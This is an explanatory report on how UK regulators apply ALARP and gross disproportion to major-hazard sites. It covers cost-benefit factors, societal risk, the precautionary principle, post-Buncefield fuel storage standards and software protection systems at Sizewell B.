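The part in brackets is the cost of preventing one death. Dividing it by the value of preventing a death gives the same result as dividing the total cost by the total money value of the deaths prevented. A factor of 1 means that the measure costs as much as the harm it prevents is worth, and a factor of 5 means that it costs five times as much. A measure is not worth doing if its ratio of costs to benefits is higher than the "disproportion factor" that counts as gross in the circumstances, according to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft held by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association that summarises HSE's view.

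The value of preventing a death is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is not a price for anyone's life. In R2P2, HSE used about £1m, taken from the appraisal of road schemes. At that value, an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each did so, they would pay £1m between them and could expect to prevent one death. HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them. By 2008 the general figure was about £1.65m. UKOPA's current guide for pipeline companies, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), updates the 2001 figure for inflation to about £2.5m and treats it as a minimum.

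HSE also limits what counts as a cost. Under the rules in R2P2 that HSE wrote for appraising its own regulations, the cost includes installation, operation, maintenance and any production lost as a direct result of the measure. It does not include the extra price of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do. Savings, such as less damage to plant, reduce the cost. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. In the HID circular, HSE also expected duty holders to deduct their savings and not to inflate their costs.

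The HID circular gave inspectors yardsticks for judging whether the disproportion is gross, which the sum alone does not show. When a risk is close to being broadly acceptable, a measure's factor must exceed a threshold of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, before the duty holder can leave the measure out. HSE suggested 2 as well as 1 because the estimates are so uncertain that factors of 1 and 2 may not differ significantly. At the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, the threshold is at least 10. Between these points, inspectors use professional judgement.

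Other rules of thumb are similar. According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE's evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. UKOPA recommends a threshold of 10 unless a company has already set its own. This is stricter than HSE's factor for low risks, but it may be too lenient near the limit of tolerability, where the HID circular said "at least" 10. The COMAH circular was less demanding there, since it mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value.

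HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider when judging gross disproportion. Some critics think the test's weighting towards safety is a mistake. HSE also says that a duty holder cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to argue that a risk is ALARP, or use one to undermine existing good practice.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an operator estimates that an accident would happen twice every 10,000 years on average and kill 15 people. For £500,000, it could install a shut-off system that would last 20 years and make the accident a tenth as frequent. Preventing a death is assumed to be worth £2m.

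Without the system, the expected number of deaths over the 20 years is 0.0002 × 15 × 20, or 0.06. With the system, it is 0.006. The system prevents 0.054 expected deaths, worth £108,000. It costs about £9.3m for each death prevented, which gives a proportion factor of about 4.6.

Whether the operator must install the system depends on how much risk people already face. Suppose the 15 victims would be among 35 people who live beside the site. Each resident's risk of death would then be about 1 in 12,000 a year, just below the limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Near that limit the threshold is about 10, so a factor of 4.6 does not excuse the operator from installing the system.

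Now suppose that the accident, the cost and the expected number of deaths stay the same, but the victims would come from 2,000 commuters who use a nearby railway station. Each commuter's risk is about 1 in 670,000 a year, which is close to broadly acceptable. The threshold is then only 1 or 2, so the operator may be able to leave the system out, judged on individual risk alone.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of frequency, which HSE warned could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

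| True frequency of the accident | Deaths prevented over 20 years | Value of preventing them | Proportion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 years | 0.54 | £1,080,000 | 0.46 |
| 2 in 10,000 years | 0.054 | £108,000 | 4.6 |
| 2 in 100,000 years | 0.0054 | £10,800 | 46 |

If the accident is ten times more frequent than the operator thinks, the system costs less than half the value of the deaths it prevents, and the operator must install it. If the accident is ten times less frequent, the cost is probably grossly disproportionate wherever the risk falls in the tolerable region. At a frequency of 2 accidents in 1,000 years, each of the 35 residents would also have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of dying each year, which is far above the limit, so the operator would have to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

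Other assumptions make less difference. With UKOPA's value of £2.5m per death, the factor falls from 4.6 to 3.7. If instead the system would save the operator £200,000 in damage to its plant, the net cost is £300,000 and the factor is 2.8. Discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future, raises the factor from 4.6 to a little over 5, because the operator in the example pays at the start and the benefits arrive over 20 years. HSE's principles recommend a rate of 3.5% a year for costs. The effective rate for safety benefits is only 1.5%, because HSE assumes that people value safety more as they become richer.

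HSE tells duty holders to repeat the analysis with different assumptions, especially when using it to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. An operator whose factor stays above the threshold under every plausible frequency has a fairly strong case, but the operator in this example does not.

The order in which an operator considers its options can also distort the calculation. Suppose it first assumes it will install a cheap alarm that halves the frequency of the accident. The shut-off system would then prevent only half as many deaths, so its factor would double to about 9.3 and it would look unreasonable, even though it is the better measure. In the HID circular, HSE required duty holders to compare all the options for a hazard with the same baseline, which prevents this.

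### Accidents that kill many people at once

The commuters in the example each face a small risk, but 15 of them could die together. HSE therefore looks at societal risk as well as individual risk. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for assessors, HSE says that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Under the HID circular, inspectors considered the two kinds of risk separately, and the operator had to implement a measure if it was reasonably practicable on the basis of either one.

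Specialists usually show societal risk on an FN curve, a graph of the combined frequency (F) of all accidents that would kill a given number of people (N) or more. R2P2's criterion, 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 years, is one point on such a graph. Suppose a site has four possible accidents, each of which would kill 60 people and has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 years. Each accident would meet the criterion on its own, but together they have a frequency of 1 in 2,500 years, so the site fails.

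An operator cannot avoid this by assessing each tank separately. In R2P2, HSE applies the criterion to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls within a site boundary, or a whole cross-country pipeline. UKOPA notes that a pipeline company must choose a length of pipe over which to add up the accidents. It also says that individual risk is rarely an issue by itself for these pipelines, and that tolerability depends more on societal risk.

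The COMAH circular's method scales the limit for 15 deaths to about 1 in 1,500 years, and the start of the broadly acceptable region to about 1 in 150,000 years. The invented accident has a frequency of 1 in 5,000 years, so it is much closer to the limit than to the broadly acceptable region. The operator might be able to defend a factor of 4.6 on individual risk, but would find it much harder to defend on societal risk, even though HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk at the time.

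HSE also used a simpler measure, potential loss of life, which is the average number of deaths expected each year from all the accidents on a site. HSE came to prefer this measure after research cast doubt on "scale aversion", the practice of giving one large accident more weight than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total. An accident that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years has the same potential loss of life as one that kills a single person every 1,000 years.

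The circular put the upper boundary for this measure at 75,000 and the lower one at 520. It gave no unit, but the figures match the criterion if they are deaths per million years. In that unit, the invented accident scores 3,000 before the operator installs the shut-off system and 300 afterwards, which is below the lower boundary and therefore broadly acceptable. On the FN graph, the same accident would still be in the tolerable region after the improvement. HSE warned inspectors that its tools gave only an indication of societal risk, so neither result would have settled whether the operator needed to do more.

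Inspectors could also consider who was at risk. In the COMAH circular, HSE said that hospitals, children and elderly people near a site might justify a higher threshold for gross disproportion, because they are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable to the hazard.

### The new guideline for COMAH sites

Operators have not applied these methods consistently, and in 2020 trade associations asked HSE to clarify what it expected. In September 2021, the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, which brings together industry and regulators, began writing a guideline on assessing the risk of human harm from major hazards. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Jim Neilson of HSE and Carolyn Nicholls of the consultancy RAS, sets out the method.

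The operator considers further measures in the last of four stages, after identifying the possible major accidents, analysing their causes, frequency and effects, and assessing whether the total risk is tolerable. Before this last stage, the risk must already be tolerable, and the operator must have applied the hierarchy of controls and relevant good practice, or developed its measures from first principles if there is no good practice. An operator therefore cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or a missing standard precaution.

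For each accident, the operator then lists possible further measures and estimates the cost and benefits of each. The benefits include preventing deaths, serious injuries and, where appropriate, environmental damage. The operator may discount future costs and benefits. It applies a disproportion factor, then tests how much the answer depends on its assumptions. This produces a list of justified measures with a timescale. The operator has shown that its risks are ALARP only when it has implemented all of these measures.

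This is largely the method of the older guidance, set out in one place and in more detail. Neilson and Nicholls also describe mistakes that the working group wanted to correct. Some operators had treated R2P2 as guidance for industry, which it is not. Others proposed dividing the risk to the most exposed worker by the number of shifts or teams, arguing that each person was on site only part of the time. The group agreed on an approach to such divisions.

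The guideline had apparently not been published by early December 2026. Neilson and Nicholls expected it in the first half of the year, after a consultation. CATCH (2025), which runs a network for major hazard companies, reported in November 2025 that a draft was available for review. In Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, RAS moved the expected date to later in 2026 and predicted that the regulator would expect operators to meet the guideline once published. ESR Technology, a consultancy that helped test drafts at existing COMAH sites, describes it as "forthcoming" on an undated page. The draft shows where practice is heading, but operators cannot cite it as an established standard until it is published.

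### When nobody knows the likelihood

All of these calculations need a frequency, and a new technology may have no records from which to estimate one. R2P2 warns that even where records exist, using the wrong sample or period can give a misleading estimate.

In R2P2, HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what might go wrong but not how likely it is or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where they have overlooked something that matters. HSE's remedy for ignorance is to involve people from many disciplines and to work openly, so that others can point out what the assessors have missed.

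HSE adjusts its method to the degree of uncertainty. When likelihood and consequences are both fairly well known, it uses conventional risk assessment and tests the assumptions. As the likelihood becomes less certain, it focuses more on the consequences, and at the extreme it assumes the event will happen. If the consequences are also unclear, it assumes plausible ones. For example, HSE may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and require very strict controls without waiting for a reliable estimate of how many people would fall ill.

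The assessor constructs credible scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the hazard is. HSE accepts that this is narrower than a full risk assessment, but thinks this may not matter much if the scenarios reflect what could really happen. For a new hazard that resembles an existing one, HSE compares the two. It also looks in comparable activities for good practice that a duty holder could adopt or modify.

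The assumption that an accident will happen seems to be a way of choosing suitable controls, not a probability of 1 to put into the cost-benefit formula. In the invented example, a probability of 1 would mean 15 certain deaths, valued at £30m, and with a threshold of 10 the operator would have to spend up to £300m to prevent them. HSE does not demand this. It says that the bias towards safety should reflect "a proper judgement of the degree of caution needed in the circumstances", and should increase with the uncertainty, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations.

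The HID circular took its two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle from R2P2, but changed the second. The first is that there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur. Under R2P2, someone could meet this condition by showing that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how it could cause harm, peer reviewed where necessary.

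Under R2P2, the second condition is that the evidence is too weak to continue the risk assessment, whereas in the HID circular HSE asked whether it was too weak to rule out a particular measure. The circular's version is more practical for an inspector because the answer can differ between measures at the same site. An operator might not know whether to expect an accident once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000 years. It could rule out a £500m rebuild under either estimate, but perhaps not a £50,000 valve.

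Uncertainty therefore counts against the operator, because it cannot show gross disproportion without a credible estimate of the benefit. This helps to explain why the HID circular relied on "prima facie reasonable" measures when the uncertainty was large. A measure qualifies on engineering grounds if it would work, deals with a credible accident and does not have an obviously absurd cost. Inspectors were to discuss such measures with the operator and agree what to do.

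An operator can also test how far its decision depends on an assumption by calculating how frequent the accident would have to be for the measure to be compulsory. In the invented example, the answer is about 1 in 11,000 years with a threshold of 10, and about 1 in 2,200 years with a threshold of 2. The operator then needs only good evidence that the true frequency is below that level, not a precise estimate. Without that evidence, it cannot use cost to justify leaving the system out.

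HSE also gives more weight to consequences when a hazard could cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. Two accidents with the same expected number of deaths may therefore call for different degrees of caution. But HSE's preferred measure, potential loss of life, treats them as equal. HSE never fully reconciled the two approaches in its circulars, and left the weighting to the assessment team's judgement.

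Although the circulars are gone, UKOPA still tells pipeline companies, in a guide from January 2026, to use the precautionary principle if they cannot assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty to decide whether it is reasonably practicable. The guide refers them to R2P2 for the principle.

More information can later change the decision. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that repeated, thorough searches that find no danger may be some evidence that none exists. Research and inspection do not make an accident less likely by themselves. Frequent inspections can show that a component is about to fail, but someone still has to replace it. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

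R2P2 places an activity in the unacceptable region if HSE cannot find a control that it is confident would work in practice, or if society will not accept the risk even with the available controls. HSE then considers banning the activity.

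## How have inspectors applied this at fuel, chemical and offshore sites?

Most of the public evidence about what inspectors have asked for concerns petrol storage. After an explosion at the Buncefield depot in December 2005, regulators and industry agreed a stricter standard for large petrol tanks, and inspectors checked existing sites against it. There is far less evidence of inspectors asking a single operator to go beyond an accepted standard. Inspectors and operators seem to settle most of those questions privately, in correspondence and on site visits.

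### What happens to a safety report

The operator of an upper-tier site sends its safety report to the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators that jointly enforce COMAH. HSE normally leads on risks to people and the environmental regulator on risks to the environment. A new site must submit its report before it starts operating, and the Authority must assess it, according to a review of COMAH enforcement by BIS, then the government's business department.

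The Authority's staff follow the Safety Report Assessment Manual, which HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* also makes available to operators. The manual has nine sets of criteria, most of them for a particular specialism, such as mechanical engineering, process safety, human factors or emergency response. The "predictive" set covers the operator's analysis of possible accidents. According to HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, assessors must decide whether the report makes the demonstrations the regulations require. How much information they expect from a site depends partly on what is proportionate.

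Detailed technical guidance supplements the criteria, listing measures for each type of equipment and summarising past accidents. A 2007 note in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* warns that HSE had not updated this detailed guidance since the COMAH regime began, and that assessors should use it only as an aide-memoire. An operator whose precautions match the guidance therefore cannot assume that they are up to date.

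None of the nine sets is devoted to measures beyond good practice. HSE states the test for such measures most plainly in L111, its guide to the 2015 regulations. There it asks operators the same two questions as in its withdrawn COMAH circular, what more they could do and why they have not done it, so the circular was not the only source of these questions.

The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) quotes that passage and shows inspectors how to apply it. The guide is for officers of the environmental agencies, but the Authority believes that the same general principles should apply to people and to the environment. Like the circular, the guide calls for a search for further measures when the risk is in the middle region of the tolerability framework. It includes a simple table in which the operator lists, for each possible accident, the options, the benefit and cost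 of each, whether the cost is grossly disproportionate, and either the date by which it will carry out the option or its reason for rejecting it.

An operator must give a fuller justification for rejecting an option that is current good practice. The Authority does not consider that an operator has taken all measures necessary until it has accepted and verified the operator's demonstration. Operators of lower-tier sites do not write safety reports, so inspectors normally ask for their demonstrations during a visit.

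When a report falls short, the assessors ask for more information. Mike Nicholas and Aidan Whitfield of the Environment Agency write in *The Buncefield Accident and the Environmental Consequences for Fuel Storage Sites* (2013) that many assessments used to last more than a year because of repeated requests. In 2008 the Authority introduced a procedure for finishing assessments within a year and leaving any remaining issues to site inspections. The Environment Agency also cut its COMAH inspectors from more than 100, who each spent about 5% of their time on this work, to about 20 specialists, who spent about 40%.

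The operator can resolve a shortfall by committing to an improvement on an agreed timetable, or by justifying its existing arrangements. If it disagrees with the Authority, it can use a challenge procedure that the regulators developed with industry. If it does nothing, inspectors can issue a formal notice.

Operators can sometimes resolve an inspector's concern with an explanation rather than new equipment. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) describes a chemical reactor whose operator monitored both the oxygen and the fuel in the mixture. Such a mixture cannot burn if it contains too much fuel or too little oxygen. The regulator inferred that the operator was relying on the high fuel content, and reasonably asked why it did not treat the fuel monitors as safety equipment. The operator replied that it was relying on low oxygen, treated the oxygen monitors as safety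 equipment, and used the fuel monitors only to help run the plant.

### Fuel storage before Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a level gauge failed while petrol was flowing into a tank at Buncefield, about 25 km north of London. The tank overflowed, and in the calm air the petrol formed a large vapour cloud, which exploded about 40 minutes later. The fire involved more than 20 tanks and burned for four days. Over 40 people were injured but nobody died, largely because it was early Sunday morning. Nicholas and Whitfield put the economic cost at around £1bn.

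Before the accident, the sector had no uniform practice for preventing overfills. Regulators at the COMAH Competent Authority noted in a draft standard, *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), that some depots had fully automatic systems independent of the tank's gauge, while others relied on simple manual ones. A manual system depends on someone noticing that the tank is too full and closing a valve in time.

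Petrol tanks stand inside bunds, walled enclosures that catch escaping liquid. According to Nicholas and Whitfield, many bunds fell below what the industry considered good practice at the time. Pipes ran through the bund walls and the joints in the walls could not resist fire, so the bunds were likely to fail in a prolonged blaze. Very few sites had "tertiary containment", a further barrier to keep fuel and firewater on site if a bund fails. Operators' safety reports had usually assumed a fire in one tank, so they had not assessed how much liquid a fire across several bunds would produce.

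### The new standards

In 2006 the regulators and industry set up a task group to turn the lessons of Buncefield into practical guidance. Its successor, the Process Safety Leadership Group, brought together trade associations, the Trades Union Congress, HSE and the environmental agencies. According to the official response in the UK government's *The Buncefield Investigation*, HSE's own priorities were overfill protection, staff competence and numbers, and control of fuel transfers. HSE wanted the depot receiving the fuel to be able to stop the delivery itself.

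The group published its final standards as HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). They apply in full to above-ground petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Each of these tanks should have an overfill prevention system that meets at least safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1). A SIL 1 system fails no more than one time in ten when it is needed, and a SIL 2 system no more than one time in a hundred. The operator must also carry out a risk assessment to find out whether its tank needs a higher level.

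Nicholas and Whitfield illustrate what the levels achieve with a petrol tank that, without an automatic system, typically overflows about once in 500 years. On a site without tertiary containment, they estimate a chance of about 1 in 7,000 a year that an overflow will seriously pollute water. A SIL 1 system reduces this to about 1 in 240,000, which might be tolerable if ALARP. A SIL 2 system reduces it to about 1 in 2.4 million, which might be broadly acceptable. These figures are for one tank, so a refinery with 100 such tanks, all with SIL 2 systems, would have a combined chance of about 1 in 24,000 a year.

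The same example helps show why operators would have struggled to reject the new systems on grounds of cost. On its assumption that 1 overflow in 100 causes a vapour cloud explosion, each unprotected tank has a 1 in 50,000 chance of one each year. The regulators counted 690 tanks in Britain that held petrol or similar liquids. If all had been unprotected, there would have been an explosion about once every 72 years.

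The regulators assumed that upgrading a tank to prevent leaks and overfills would cost around £500,000. Suppose the new system lasts 20 years, meets SIL 1 and prevents explosions that would each cost £1bn, as Buncefield did. Its expected benefit is then about £390,000 per tank, which gives a proportion factor of about 1.3 before counting any deaths. If explosions were ten times rarer, the factor would be about 13. This rough calculation omits discounting, and the regulators did not rely on it. They made SIL 1 the benchmark for every tank in scope and used risk assessment to decide which tanks needed more.

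The standards covered valves and containment as well as overfilling:

| Subject | Practice found at existing sites | Standard for new tanks | Allowance for existing tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfill prevention | Anything from simple manual systems to independent automatic ones | At least SIL 1, preferably automatic and separate from the gauge | Other measures if an automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere |
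| Valve on the outlet pipe | Some manual valves, and some remote ones that did not fail safe | A fire-safe remote valve that closes if its power or control fails | An assessment of whether fitting or upgrading the valve is reasonably practicable |
| Bund | Many with weak joints and pipes through the walls | Impermeable and fire-resistant, with enough capacity for a tank failure and firewater | Upgrading so far as is reasonably practicable, over 10 to 20 years in some cases |
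| Tertiary containment | Absent from most sites | A plan for limiting the spread of liquid if the bund fails or overflows | Upgrading so far as is reasonably practicable |

The COMAH Competent Authority had set out the containment requirements a year earlier, in *Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments* (2008). A bund should normally hold at least 110% of the largest tank's capacity or 25% of the capacity of all its tanks, whichever is greater. Nicholas and Whitfield report an estimate that the improvements together would cost £650m to £950m for 95 sites, spread over 20 years.

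### How inspectors checked existing sites

The Authority first reviewed more than 100 sites where a similar accident could happen. Operators had until June 2007 to assess how reliable their overfill systems needed to be, and until November 2007 to improve their arrangements for maintenance, testing and operation. HSE and its laboratory then examined a sample of the assessments and found some fundamental errors.

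Some simple improvements, which the task group called "quick wins", did not need to wait for a full assessment. One was to seal the joints in bunds with fireproof material and cover them with metal plates. Most operators did this quickly, although inspectors had to issue notices to one oil company.

After the final standards came out in 2009, each operator had six months to compare its petrol tanks with them and record the gaps, and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the Authority. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether the operator had found the right gaps and set a reasonable timetable. The Authority also made loss of containment an inspection priority at all COMAH sites, including those that did not store petrol. An inspection programme on a priority topic typically lasts about two years and includes every upper-tier site.

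In mid-2011, eight operators of fuel terminals had still not submitted plans for improving their containment, according to Nicholas and Whitfield. By the end of that year only one still had not, and the Authority issued notices to it. Some refineries argued that they needed more time for detailed assessments, and the Authority gave them until the end of 2012. Nicholas and Whitfield expected the improvements themselves to take up to 15 years. On that estimate, some sites would still be finishing them in the second half of the 2020s.

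### What the regulators excused

The main exception for overfill systems was made for safety reasons. If an automatic valve closes suddenly, the moving fuel can send a surge of pressure back along the pipeline and damage it. In its 2008 draft, the COMAH Competent Authority proposed giving existing sites with this problem three years to install a practical solution once one had been developed. The final standards instead allowed operators to use other measures if they gave a "robust demonstration" that these would work as well. The measures still had to include a system of at least SIL 1.

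The regulators also softened their position on automation. They had concluded in the draft that an overfill system should be fully automatic, to avoid human error, but changed this to "preferably" automatic in the final standards. At an existing tank where automation would create more serious risks, a person can form part of the system if the operator shows that this person can act reliably and in time. However, the group thought it unlikely that a system with a person in it could be rated above SIL 1, so a site that needed SIL 2 would probably have to automate.

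Cost mattered more for remote shut-off valves. A review of operators' assessments found that some operators had asserted that these valves were not reasonably practicable, without following HSE's method for deciding. In the assessments that did follow it, replacing a manual valve with a remote one brought a worthwhile improvement. But where a tank already had a remote valve that did not fail safe, the review concluded that upgrading it was not reasonably practicable. The operator could instead protect the valve's cables from fire and test it rigorously. This is the clearest example of regulators excusing operators from a modern standard while still expecting them to reduce the risk in another way.

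The most difficult work on bunds was underneath the tanks, because making a bund impermeable could mean lifting a large tank to lay a membrane and build a new base. At existing sites where the risk was tolerable, the 2009 standards made improvements to bund linings subject to an ALARP assessment of risk, cost and practicality. Refineries had a further objection to the overfill systems. A typical depot has two or three pipelines feeding its tanks and needs a remote valve on each, but a refinery has many more filling routes and each needs its own expensive valve. The Authority gave the refineries more time to assess this but did not excuse them.

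The published accounts describe these allowances by type but do not list the tanks that received them or give the calculations that inspectors accepted. They therefore do not show how large a disproportion had to be before the regulators treated it as gross.

### Raising good practice and going beyond it

After Buncefield, much of the work on bunds only brought sites up to existing good practice. The COMAH Competent Authority said in its containment policy that its measures "largely confirm and summarise current good practice". Many of the sites were more than 40 years old, and some had come under COMAH only recently. Because so many operators had to spend so much, Buncefield can be mistaken for a case of inspectors demanding more than good practice.

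Regulators and industry raised the standard of good practice for overfill prevention. Before 2005, an operator could defend a manual system by pointing to other depots that had one. By 2009, SIL 1 was the benchmark for the whole sector. BS EN 61511, the standard that defines SIL 1 for process plants, dated from 2004, and some depots already had independent automatic systems. The group therefore made a level of protection that the best-equipped sites had already reached the minimum for every site.

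The regulators consulted the industry, worked out where the leading companies' standard would cause problems and published the result, rather than simply enforcing that standard against other companies. This is how HSE says "best practice" should become good practice. In its 2016 guide, the COMAH Competent Authority says that when some operators achieve a higher standard, inspectors can reasonably challenge others about whether it has in effect become good practice. The guide lists as examples of good practice both the containment policy and the 2009 standards, which it suggests sectors with no guidance of their own on bunds may be able to use.

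The guide also limits how far an operator can use cost to justify staying below the new minimum. The Authority says that upgrading an existing site to good practice is "not strictly subject to cost-benefit analysis in the ALARP sense", although the measures and timetable must be proportionate. An operator can still include a cost-benefit analysis in its justification for keeping what it has.

The fuel programme came closest to requiring more than the common minimum with SIL 2. Nicholas and Whitfield report that in most cases operators had fitted SIL 2 protection to their petrol tanks or were doing so. Their own risk assessments called for it, usually because of the danger to people. The potential for a large accident therefore led to more protection than the SIL 1 benchmark at most sites. But the 2009 standards themselves required those risk assessments, so an operator that installed SIL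 2 was arguably still following good practice. The case supports the idea that a minimum standard may not be enough at a particular site, but it does not show an inspector identifying an extra measure and overruling an operator that had followed the standard in full.

### Faults in operators' arguments

The operators knew that the regulators would examine their overfill assessments, so the errors in them are informative. Most of the assessments used layers of protection analysis, which starts with how often something might go wrong and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose filling goes wrong once in 10 years and two safeguards each fail one time in 10. If the safeguards are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

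Now suppose that both safeguards depend on the same person, who is supposed to watch the level and respond to the alarm. If that person has left the control room, both safeguards fail. They therefore count as only one, and the tank overflows once in 100 years. Counting them as two is a tenfold error, which is enough to make a tank that needs SIL 2 appear to need only SIL 1.

The COMAH Competent Authority found this kind of double counting among the assessments it reviewed. In other assessments, operators assumed that people made fewer mistakes than was realistic, claimed valve reliability they could not justify, or ignored the possibility that one fault could disable several pieces of equipment. Some compared the risk of a single accident with a target meant for all the hazards on a site, which made that risk look more acceptable than it was. The Authority warned that it might therefore question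 whether these operators had shown that their risks were ALARP. It also listed problems that no operator could easily avoid, such as uncertainty about whether a vapour cloud would ignite.

Some of the same faults were still common enough in 2016 for the COMAH Competent Authority to warn its inspectors about them. One is a tank whose high-level alarm and automatic shut-off rely on the same sensor. If the sensor fails, neither works, so the operator can claim credit for only one safeguard. Another is an operator's claim that a bund rules out a major accident, when it only makes one less likely.

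HSE had collected similar problems from across its work in HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a research report of 2003 known as RR151, which has 26 case studies. According to a summary by JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, the pitfalls include:

- carrying out an assessment to justify a decision that the company has already made;
- using a generic assessment where the site needs a specific one;
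- considering the risk from only one activity;
- leaving out employees with practical knowledge of the work;
- failing to connect the hazards with the measures that control them;
- doing nothing with the results.

The operators who asserted that remote valves were not reasonably practicable seem to have made the first of these mistakes. An inspector can often detect it by asking which other options the operator considered and what would have changed its mind.

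Operators can also misuse cost-benefit analysis to justify lowering a standard. An operator might calculate that maintaining an alarm costs more than the harm it prevents, and propose removing it. Slides from a UKOPA meeting of pipeline operators (2006) repeat HSE's warning against this. The calculation is particularly unreliable here because the alarm may be the reason a site has had no accidents.

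### What practitioners say

Rushton and Finch, of the consultancy ESR Technology, have helped many operators prepare ALARP demonstrations. They find that the usual weakness is a lack of argument. They compare a safety report to a bridge that has to carry a load across a river. Some operators, they say, stand with their backs to the river and throw bricks over their shoulders. When the inspector says there is no bridge, they ask how many more bricks they need. The bricks are data sheets, diagrams and equipment specifications, and the operator has not explained how these show that the plant is safe.

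Rushton and Finch describe a company that sent its safety report only to its safety manager and control room, and they ask how the directors could have agreed to a report they had apparently not been sent. In another case, an operator had assessed its accidents in several studies, which used different assumptions and sometimes gave different results. Rushton and Finch think the operator had to make clear which study it had relied on when it decided that no further measures were necessary, though it did not have to reconcile every figure.

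They support HSE's view that good practice is often enough. They say the shortest demonstration need only claim that good practice covers the whole activity and that the operator is following it. Looking for additional measures may then be disproportionate. They also think the regulator should not normally insist on one process technology or one make of component, since this would be prescriptive and anti-competitive. An operator that chooses a less safe process may have to compensate with other measures.

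In its introductory guide, HSE asks operators only to review new methods from time to time. Rushton and Finch want management to search continually for improvements that have become reasonably practicable, so that the company stays ahead of what the law requires. The difference may be small in practice, because an operator that never looks for new measures cannot know whether one has become reasonably practicable.

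They also argue that measures regulators press for on humanitarian grounds often turn out to have been good business. They offer no figures, and companies are more likely to remember the accidents that happened than the precautions that proved unnecessary. But Buncefield is consistent with their argument, since the accident cost about 2,000 times the estimated cost of upgrading one tank.

### Offshore installations

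HSE uses the same regulatory model for offshore oil and gas installations as for onshore chemical plants, so inspectors probably ask the same questions there. But there appears to be no well-documented offshore case in which HSE demanded a particular measure beyond the accepted standard, the operator argued against it, and the outcome was published. Rushton and Finch have also worked on offshore demonstrations, but all their case studies come from COMAH sites.

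The best public examples are two decisions made by companies in Oil & Gas UK's guidance, one about a seabed isolation valve and the other about a corroding caisson. In both cases the operator went further than any settled practice required, and its reasoning was close to what HSE asks for. But neither case shows what an inspector would have done if the company had decided to leave out the valve or keep the platform running.

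## What did regulators ask for when the technology was new?

After Buncefield, inspectors could compare each petrol tank with a published standard. When a technology is new, there may be no standard for it, or only one written for something else. British regulators have faced this problem with computers that shut down nuclear reactors, with pipelines and wells for captured carbon dioxide, and with space launches. In each case they borrowed existing standards and made the company responsible for whatever those standards did not cover. They asked the most of reactor companies, which had to submit their software to independent checks and provide a back-up that did not use computers.

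### Computer-based protection at Sizewell B

A reactor's protection system monitors signals such as coolant temperature and shuts the reactor down if one of them goes outside its limits. It also starts the pumps and operates the valves that limit the effects of a fault. Designers traditionally built these systems from hard-wired equipment, but the main one at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was computer-based and had about 100,000 lines of code.

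The main difficulty was proving that such a system would work when needed. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explained why in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that responds correctly to one set of signals may fail on an almost identical set. Successful tests are therefore weaker evidence for software than for a beam. The group concluded that engineers must assume even fairly small programs contain design faults.

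Adding more copies of the same computer does not protect against software errors. Each protection system at Sizewell B had four channels and acted when any two of them detected a fault, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992). This arrangement copes with a broken component in one channel, but channels that run the same software share its errors and may all fail together.

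The target was also very demanding. Welbourne notes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that many regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases from a plant to be less than about one in a million years. Some faults that trigger the protection system, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so the system must fail less than once in 10 million demands. To be 95% confident of meeting that target through testing alone, engineers would need about 30 million realistic tests without a failure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000.

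HSE's nuclear inspectors, then called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had one directly relevant standard to draw on. This was IEC 880, on software for reactor safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 1986. Welbourne says that no other document then defined requirements for process computers with a safety role. The inspectors also learned from British military software and from the Darlington reactors in Canada. Canadian regulators did not decide to apply IEC 880 at Darlington until the work was well advanced, and the designers had to restate their requirements in formal logic, analyse the code and run about 10,000 simulated shutdowns.

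By 1992 the British inspectors had been meeting American, Canadian and French regulators for several years, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament. The minister who reported this said comparison with international standards was only one part of the inspectors' assessment.

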